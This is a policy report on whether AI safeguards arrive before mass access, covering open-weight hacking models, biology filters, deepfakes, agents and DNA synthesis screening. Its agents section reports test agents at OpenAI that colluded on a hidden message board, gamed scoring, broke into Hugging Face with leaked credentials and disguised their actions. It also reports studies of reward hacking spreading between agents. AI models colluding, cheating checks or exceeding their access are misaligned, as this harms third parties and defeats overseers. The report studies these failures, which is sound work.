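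Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows how quickly a capable organisation can work. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, after getting access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, so April's total was about 14 times the usual monthly rate. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla also credits its engineers, who had become much better at steering the models and filtering out false alarms.

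Other defenders shouldn't expect to match that. Mozilla employs security engineers, controls the whole browser and can send updates directly to its users. A flaw in shared code may sit inside thousands of products from different companies, each of which has to update its own. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it on machines that patients depend on, and some of its equipment may be too old to get updates.

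The help also reached these organisations late. Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water and healthcare had been poorly represented among the first partners. It then invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, but each had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Even an organisation that got access on the day of the announcement had only 87 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had room for about 200.

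On 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download, Anthropic expanded a separate programme that lets qualifying security professionals apply to use its most capable models with fewer filters. Some professionals had such access earlier, and others could use GLM-5.3 to check their own code. For a few, GLM-5.3 was the better option. Cornelißen mentions a commercial model that refused to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software.

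The work still helped defenders. Mozilla's April fixes meant that GLM-5.3 couldn't exploit those flaws in an up-to-date Firefox in September. By the day of the announcement, the projects behind OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had repaired the flaws that Anthropic described. Without managed access, attackers might have found some of those flaws first. Glasswing made the most widely used software safer, but it could do little to shorten the time between a repair and its installation.

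### How a fix can help an attacker

That delay became more dangerous as AI improved. Open-source developers do much of their work in public. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the new code appears in the project's public files before users get it in the next update. Until then, anyone can study the change for clues to the flaw.

Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This worked fairly well when only rare experts could turn a few changed lines of code into an attack, and each could study only a few changes at a time.

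In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The victim only had to click once. An attacker who repeated this after each set of fixes might always have a short period in which even users with every available update installed were exposed.

Fixing 423 bugs in a month is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the published fixes also give attackers many hints about flaws that remain in users' software until the update ships. Fixing flaws is still far better than leaving them, since attackers with capable models can find many without hints. Mozilla could reduce the danger by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, or by keeping the most serious ones private until the update is ready. Both would require changing how an open-source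 project works, which takes longer than writing a single fix.

People who update late face the same problem for longer. If a company installs a fix three months after its release, attackers have those three months to build an attack that works against that company. Shortly after Mythos Preview was announced, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws. Epoch's result supports that prediction, though Epoch built its attacks for research and didn't measure how often criminals do the same.

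### The attacks of autumn 2026

Reports of real attacks rose soon after GLM-5.3's release. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

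Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports from organisations of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. The article suggests that AI played a part in many of the cases. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

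Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August and the NCSC dates the rise from September, so the timing fits the idea that GLM-5.3 caused it. But GLM-5.2 had already been available since June and Kimi K3 since July, and people had had time to build convenient programs around these models. Attackers who bought resold accounts didn't need any model's weights. They got access because the provider's checks on who was using the service failed.

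To tell these causes apart, investigators would need to know which model each attacker used. If the attacker had an account with a closed model, the provider may have records that show this, but no developer has logs when an attacker runs downloaded weights on rented machines. The kind of access that worries people most is therefore the hardest to link to attacks with confidence, so a lack of proof that open models contributed to attacks is only weak evidence that they are harmless.

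The Japanese numbers need care too, because they count reports rather than attacks. One break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of clients may lead to a separate report from each client. News coverage of AI attacks may also have led organisations to look harder for breaches or report them sooner. The nearly eightfold rise is too large to ignore, but it covers only 16 days, and the numbers don't show how much of it came from AI, let alone from one model.

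The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, most attackers were doing familiar things more often, such as trying stolen passwords or looking for machines that had missed an update. They weren't relying on Mythos Preview's distinctive ability to find unknown flaws and build complete exploits for them. This is roughly what Saxe expected, and it suggests that the buffer for the more ordinary capability, which ended in June, mattered more this autumn than the one that ended in August.

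The NCSC could only assess attacks that somebody had noticed. An intruder who uses an unknown flaw is less likely to set off an alarm, so its assessment probably underrepresents the most skilled attacks. Such attacks may also become more common once criminals have had time to learn what GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can do.

The NCSC's judgement supports, in one sense, the claim that safety techniques mature before mass access, because the protections that would have stopped these attacks existed years before the models did. But those protections applied only where someone had set them up, so they failed because their coverage was incomplete, as the filters on closed models had.

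A commentary on Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should focus on securing their own systems and those of private companies. The autumn attacks support the advice on security more clearly than the claim that the battle is unwinnable, because better basic security would have helped against every kind of attacker the NCSC described, whether they used open weights or a resold account. Six more months before the capability became public would have greatly helped software makers with long lists of flaws to repair, but would have done much less for an organisation that had put off basic precautions for years.

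## Which came first for biology, fake images and autonomous agents?

The order differed among the three. Anthropic and OpenAI switched on stronger biology safeguards when they launched the models that seemed to need them, though those safeguards don't apply to models whose weights people have downloaded. Convincing fake images reached the public years before any serious legal remedy did. Autonomous agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are already in everyday use, but their developers can't yet reliably keep them within their instructions.

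### Biology safeguards came before proof of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they are meant to make the company's models harder to use for catastrophic harm and their weights harder to steal. Anthropic's policy requires these protections whenever the company can't show that a model is well below a dangerous level of capability.

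Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the protections. But it later explained that models were improving on its tests, and that it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced one would help people with a basic scientific education develop a weapon. OpenAI took a similar step two months later. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as having High biological capability, and activated the safeguards that go with that rating.

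On these two services, the public got the capability and the safeguards together. This is the best recent example in AI of safety keeping pace with access, and it happened because both companies acted before they had proof of danger. The safeguards were strong, but British government testers could still get past the best biology filters with some hours of expert work.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

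A trial that summer gives some idea of whether the danger was real yet. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone on five tasks modelled on virology work, three of which formed the core. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

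Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the other group (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6. The AI group also tended to get further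 before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial included Claude Opus 4 with its filters off. The results are therefore fair evidence that Anthropic introduced its protections before the model could make many novices competent at laboratory work. Expert forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, so the trial is also a reason not to read too much into a model's score on written tests.

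The trial implies much less about the models of late 2026. Participants struggled partly because they lacked manual skill, which a better model may not do much to supply. But they also struggled because the models gave them wrong technical details, and newer models probably make fewer of those mistakes. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never showed the model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. They also tested novices, whereas a trained scientist might get more out of the same model.

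### What the models of autumn 2026 can do

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 between the two in June 2026, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 the same way, again with some uncertainty.

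Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 in this field, with several of the same weaknesses. In the company's November test of Mythos 5.2, teams used the model on research problems for 16 hours. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, that is roughly seven times as long as they took with the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

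Mowshowitz (2026) reports these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he doubts that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. An outside review by MCNAIR gives his doubt some support. It found that Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on the model's failure to offer good strategic judgement, expert ideas and well-calibrated advice. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. If poor judgement keeps a model below the threshold, one improvement in judgement could matter more than several rounds of gradually rising scores.

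Anthropic's assessment is compatible with the results from Hong and colleagues. Anthropic asks whether a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background, and errs on the side of caution when it can't tell. Hong and colleagues measured what 153 people managed to do with 2025 models. A similar trial with late-2026 models would be far more informative than either.

### The safeguards keep changing after launch

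Organisations doing beneficial work in biology or security can apply for Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For everyone else, the company adjusts what Fable blocks over time. In August it made Fable 5 block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests because so many of the blocked requests had been harmless, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 continued to block dual-use work such as virology.

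A developer can loosen a model's filter so that it answers more harmless questions and still refuses dangerous ones. The non-profit SecureBio regularly tests models from ten developers on the same 542 biology prompts, some harmless and others dangerous enough that a model should refuse them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share of harmless questions Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37 to 57 per cent in one week, while it still refused about 99 per cent of the dangerous ones. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5 per cent of the dangerous prompts in early October but only about 80 per cent a month later, so the share it let through nearly doubled.

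Developers' launch documents can't show these changes, so someone outside the company has to keep measuring. SecureBio sends its prompts without jailbreaks, so a determined attacker would do better than these figures suggest.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported. Trained people like these may be a bigger concern than the novices in the trial. Account monitoring could catch their work only because they used a service that Anthropic could watch.

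### Biology on downloaded weights

Researchers have measured the release lag much more carefully for hacking than for biology. The best evidence on biology is OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss in August 2025. Even the copy that OpenAI deliberately made harmful stayed below the company's High capability threshold, so the release probably didn't give the public the capability that Anthropic was worried about.

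Later open models very likely matched Claude Opus 4's skill in biology. Kimi K2.6, whose weights came out in April 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released three months after Opus 4 and treated as High capability in biology. A general index is an imperfect guide to one subject, particularly if a developer has filtered the model's training data. Still, by then, about 11 months after Opus 4's release, people could probably use an open model with the same level of biological skill and no filter or monitoring.

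The claim that safety comes first holds fairly well for biology on the best-defended accounts, but it fails on rented hardware unless a safeguard outside the model was ready by spring 2026. If Hong and colleagues' results still roughly apply to a model of that level, little harm may have followed. The same lag matters more for Mythos 5, which its developer thinks could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A lag of four to ten months from June 2026 would put an open equivalent between October 2026 and April 2027.

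### Fake images and voices reached the public first

Convincing fakes became public in several steps, each taking months at most. In late 2017 a user of the website Reddit began posting pornographic videos with famous actresses' faces swapped in. By January 2018 anyone with a good home computer could do the same with a free program called FakeApp. The security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and classed 96 per cent of them as non-consensual pornography, so nearly all of the early use was harmful.

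Realistic pictures from a written description came next. OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022, with a waiting list and filters against sexual images. Stability AI publicly released the weights of Stable Diffusion 138 days later, on 22 August. That gap is close to the 143 days between Claude Mythos Preview and the weights of GLM-5.3 in 2026. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off with a small change to the code.

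By February 2022, people could not reliably tell computer-generated faces from real ones. In a study published that month, the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid showed 315 people a mixture of both. The participants classified 48 per cent of the faces correctly, slightly worse than guessing. A second group, which received some training, classified 59 per cent correctly.

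Open weights then made it easy to target private individuals. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding almost 35,000 downloadable model variants, each tuned to produce pictures of a particular person. Of these variants, 96 per cent depicted women, and people had downloaded them nearly 15 million times in total since late 2022. Making a variant took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a home computer. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said that somebody had made or shared fake sexual images of them.

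Closed services also caused harm when their controls were weak. For 11 days from 29 December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in that time. Grok's developer could restrict the feature afterwards, which nobody can do for Stable Diffusion.

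Voice cloning followed a similar path about a year later. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording, and chose not to release it. That month ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning service to the public, and some users soon faked recordings of celebrities saying offensive things. That autumn Coqui published the weights of a model that could copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. In March 2025 the American magazine Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no effective way to check that the speaker had consented.

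### Do the responses to fakes work?

*Provenance marks* record where an image came from, either in data attached to the file or in a hidden pattern in the picture. In February 2021, before DALL-E 2 existed, Adobe, Microsoft and others founded a group to write a common standard. So the technique was early, but few of the places where people see images use it. The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight social platforms in October 2025, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a note they had to click to find.

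Better labelling would fix only part of the problem. A fraudster can use an open model that adds no mark, or strip out the mark afterwards. In one set of experiments, researchers removed between 93 and 99 per cent of the hidden marks by passing the pictures through another image generator. Marks can help an honest newspaper prove its photograph is real, but an image without one could be real or fake. Marks also do little for a victim of fake sexual images, who suffers whether or not viewers know the images are fake.

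The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, addresses that harm more directly by making it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The removal requirement took effect three years and nine months after the public release of Stable Diffusion.

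An experiment from before the Act suggests that a legal duty can make a large difference. In 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nude images on X. They reported half as copyright violations, which American law gives platforms a strong reason to remove, and half under X's own rules against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the first group within 25 hours, but none in the second group within three weeks.

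This was a small test of one platform, but the contrast was sharp, and the new Act uses much the same method as copyright law, so it is reasonable to hope that removal now works better. Removal still starts only after the victim has found the image, by which time others may have saved it, and the Act doesn't stop anyone from making one. Judged by the three tests of a mature safeguard, the Act may well be strong and durable on large American platforms but cover too few of the other places where images circulate.

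### Agents were in use before anyone could fully control them

Biology models and image generators do little harm unless someone misuses them, but an agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. The safeguards that matter for agents are therefore *alignment*, which means training a model to do what people intend, and monitoring what the agent does.

The public hardly had to wait for agents. Anthropic let outside developers use a model that operates a computer in October 2024, on the day it announced the ability, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent reached paying customers in July 2025. People now give agents large jobs. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports that a tester had the model move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in under a day, work that would have taken a team of engineers weeks.

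The most serious known failure happened during a test at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it from the agents' records. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, each agent supposedly isolated from the others. It had accidentally given some of them impossible exercises. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store, and one set up a message board there.

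About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. On 10 July one agent found working login details exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The next day hundreds of agents were breaking into the company's systems. Most were trying to find out how the exercises were scored so they could trick the scoring program into passing them. Some also experimented with disguising what they had done.

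Around 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but went ahead because it would help the group. The agents understood the rules, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have prevented the attack.

An internal model that OpenAI had not released did most of this. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential material from their report, though they say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. They didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had also seen agents escape their test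 environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### Cheating can spread between agents

The message board raised the question of whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests used to check it was faulty, and no correct program could pass that test. An agent could report the fault, submit correct work that failed, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to satisfy the faulty test.

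In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94 per cent did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. About a third of the agents who then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated too, even though the cheat was nearly always labelled as rejected. Vaid suggests that agents get from the record both a sense of what the group permits and a method that works.

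Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents gave warnings, the overall cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

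These were small programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often models cheat at work. The models differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which suggests that training can prevent this behaviour. But Vaid cites a study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

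Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5.5 are similarly mixed. It got the best score of any model so far on the company's main alignment test, and was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits its user set. Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. But when testers removed the extra safeguards and gave it tasks as an agent, Opus 5.5 refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

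### Why time to build outside defences helps less with agents

Defenders against hacking can use the adaptation buffer to fix flaws, but harm from agents can start at the developer, before the public has access. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May 2026, according to Greenblatt, and they attacked Hugging Face with a model that the public couldn't use. Safeguards against this risk therefore have to be mature by the time the developer first runs the model with access to anything important, rather than by the date of mass access.

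Many outside defences are also designed to stop attackers who have no authorised access. A company that wants an agent to answer its email or repair its software has to give it passwords and permission to change things, and defences that keep out intruders won't stop the agent from misusing that access. It is also hard to predict what a misaligned agent will go after. Hugging Face had good reason to expect thieves, but little reason to expect hundreds of agents trying to find out how somebody else's test was marked.

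Outside defences still have some value. The agents began with login details that someone had left exposed, and cancelling those logins would have closed at least one route. Companies can also give each agent only the access it needs and require a person to approve anything irreversible. But every company that uses agents has to take these steps itself, and some won't.

Mass access matters differently for autonomous agents, because it multiplies rare failures. If an agent went seriously wrong once in a million tasks, and people gave agents ten million tasks a day, about ten would go seriously wrong every day. Vaid's results suggest that these failures might also cluster, since agents that share their work can fail together. Delaying a release by a few months would reduce this risk if the developer used the time to improve the model's alignment, but would do much less if everyone simply waited.

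The table gives the dates for each capability, with separate columns for public access with and without a provider's controls.

| Capability | First shown (F) | Public access through an account | Public access without controls | Mature safeguard (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology help at the level of Claude Opus 4 | May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule it out | May 2025, with filters on | Probably by April 2026 | Partial, on the best-defended accounts, from May 2025 |
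| Face-swapped video | Late 2017 | Not needed | January 2018 | Not yet; US removal duty from May 2026 |
| Realistic images from text | April 2022 | Summer 2022 | August 2022 | Not yet; US removal duty for intimate images from May 2026 |
| Voices copied from a few seconds of speech | January 2023 | January 2023 | Autumn 2023 | Not yet |
| Agents that operate a computer | October 2024 | October 2024 | By 2026 | Not yet |

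## Did screening come before cheap DNA synthesis?

Screening came later. The public could order DNA by post years before suppliers agreed on how to check the orders, and as of December 2026, no law in the United States, Britain or the European Union requires every supplier to check them. These checks are an important safeguard against biological misuse because they work outside the AI model, so even someone with a downloaded, unfiltered model still needs physical material. No publicly known attack has resulted from the long delay, though that may be more because laboratory work is difficult than because of the checks.

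### How mail-order DNA works

DNA is a molecule made of four chemical units, called bases, whose order carries the instructions for building a living thing or a virus. *DNA synthesis* means making DNA with a chosen order of bases from chemicals, instead of copying it from an organism. Researchers enter the sequence they want on a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. Laboratories do this every day to develop vaccines, study diseases or get bacteria to produce a drug.

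Around 2000, suppliers charged about $10 a base for a gene. In 2026 some charge 7 to 9 cents, according to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), so the price of a 1,000-base gene has fallen from about $10,000 to about $80. On these rough figures, the price has fallen by about a sixth each year. The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about two thirds a year, so regulators will have far less time to respond to AI than they have had with DNA synthesis.

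### What a supplier checks

Screening starts with software that checks the ordered sequence against a list of dangerous ones. American lists began with the *select agents*, the germs and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to health. If the software finds a match, an employee reviews the order and the customer. A university laboratory with a permit to study the germ will probably get the DNA it ordered. If nobody can explain an order, the supplier can refuse it and tell the police.

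Blue Heron Biotech was one of the first companies to screen DNA orders. It began testing a program called Blackwatch after the anthrax letters of 2001 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The program checked orders against its own database, so the company didn't have to send a customer's confidential sequence to anyone else.

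False alarms are a constant problem, because dangerous germs share many genes with harmless relatives. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from somebody with bad intentions, and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The staff then have to check about 1,000 harmless orders to find the one bad one. Short sequences make this worse, since they are more likely to match something dangerous by chance.

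Cheap DNA also makes screening harder to pay for. If an expert's review costs $40, it adds 0.4 per cent to the price of a $10,000 gene but 50 per cent to the price of an $80 one. Epstein and colleagues report that by 2009 falling prices had left suppliers little margin to pay human analysts. Better software can lower the cost of screening, but a supplier that skips it can still charge less than one that screens.

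### The early warnings

In 2002 Cello, Paul and Wimmer, three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, announced that they had made poliovirus from DNA they had ordered. The virus killed human cells in the laboratory and paralysed or killed mice. Specialists weren't surprised, because other researchers had produced the virus from a DNA copy of its genome in 1981, though they had started with material from a real virus. The Stony Brook group needed only the published sequence and commercial DNA. Wimmer told the *New York Times* that the work was meant as a warning about terrorism.

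In June 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening every DNA synthesis order. He also wanted licences for synthesis machines and their chemicals, and a clearing house that could spot related orders placed with different suppliers. The following year, scientists reconstructed the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts this as another demonstration that existing safeguards were too weak.

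In December 2004 Congress had already made it a crime to produce the smallpox virus without permission, with a prison sentence of at least 25 years. But the law defined the virus as anything that shares at least 85 per cent of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably covered the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that they could commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. The government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity later recommended repealing the provision. As in the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, legislators acted promptly but didn't yet know enough to define the virus correctly.

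In June 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London. The piece was 78 bases long, about 0.04 per cent of the virus's genome, and scientists had helped him choose it to minimise the hazard. The order showed that many suppliers didn't screen orders, or didn't always do so. Suppliers generally let sequences under 100 bases through unchecked because screening them produced false alarms.

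### Seven years to a common protocol

That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices. They hoped to prevent misuse and to head off more laws like the one on smallpox. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

In December 2006 the advisory board recommended making common screening standards compulsory and limiting federal research money to scientists who bought from suppliers that met them. It also warned that scientists didn't agree on which sequences counted as dangerous. Officials from several agencies then met and chose voluntary guidance. They reasoned that guidance would be easier to update than a law as the science changed, and wouldn't need a new regulator.

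Meanwhile, the companies argued over how thorough screening should be. In 2008 a group of German suppliers circulated a draft code under which a human expert would examine the closest match to each order. In the summer of 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic check against a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences, which was faster and cheaper but would miss more. Critics said many firms already screened more thoroughly, and the two companies had withdrawn the plan by September. The German group adopted its code on 3 November. On 19 November five other firms, including GeneArt and DNA2.0, announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and a shared screening protocol.

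The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its own proposal eight days later, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), and issued the final version in October 2010. The guidance asked suppliers to screen orders and customers, but those that didn't faced no penalty.

### Fourteen more years to a condition on funding

After 2010, DNA synthesis advanced faster than the rules. In January 2018, virologists at the University of Alberta published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox with a genome almost 30 times as long as poliovirus's. They had bought the DNA from a commercial supplier and hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Screening wouldn't necessarily have stopped them, since it is meant to let legitimate scientists through. Suppliers also can't settle the question that dominated the dispute that followed, which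 was whether the virologists should have done the work and published it.

Mehta and Hopkins count only three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) revised the 2010 guidance but was still voluntary. According to the government page *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* (ASPR), it also made recommendations to customers and to the makers of *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

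In April 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened, as the advisory board had suggested more than 17 years before. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the two planned stages. Suppliers would check stretches of 200 bases or more from 26 April 2025, and stretches of 50 or more from 13 October 2026.

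On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first of those dates, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also revoked the executive order behind it. The new order was meant to make enforcement stricter, and it called for a way to cover privately funded research too. The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, after the date for the second stage had also passed. In the meantime, suppliers didn't know which rules would last.

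| Year | Event | Years after the poliovirus synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Scientists make poliovirus from ordered DNA | 0 |
| 2005 | Scientists reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus | 3 |
| 2006 | A reporter orders a fragment of smallpox DNA | 4 |
| 2009 | Suppliers adopt the first common protocols | 7 |
| 2010 | US government issues voluntary guidance | 8 |
| 2018 | Scientists publish the horsepox synthesis | 16 |
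| 2023 | US government revises its guidance | 21 |
| 2024 | US government makes screening a condition of federal funding | 22 |
| 2025 | President Trump orders a revision | 23 |
| 2026 | US government issues the replacement policy | 24 |
| 2027 | The replacement is due to take full effect | 25 |

Voluntary controls took seven years to arrive. A funding condition took 22 years to adopt and will have taken 25 to come fully into force. After more than 24 years, there is still no legal duty on every supplier.

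Whether mass access came before mature safeguards depends on the capability in question. Anyone could buy DNA by 2006 at the latest, as the *Guardian* showed, and no mature safeguard existed then. But turning DNA into a working virus still takes more than modest skill. If mass access to that capability hasn't arrived yet, screening could still mature first, though a generation after the first demonstration.

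### The law in late 2026

The new American policy is much stricter than the one it replaces, but its main limit is the same, since it covers only federal grantees. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological risks, sets out the terms. Anyone with federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 bases or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

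Under the old framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own screening. NIST, the standards agency, will now test the screening systems, and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays specialists' reactions gathered by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but added that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

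Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that federally funded bodies make up roughly three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, so many suppliers will probably screen everybody instead of running two systems. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A later president could also rewrite the policy, as happened to the previous policy.

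American law forbids making or holding certain complete viral genomes without permission. This gives suppliers a reason to look at what they are making, but it doesn't require them to check each order and customer. Two bills would create that requirement. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Secretary to make screening compulsory for gene suppliers. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

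The major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market, because responsible firms currently compete with others that skip the checks. A third bill, H.R. 3029, would only support voluntary standards. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

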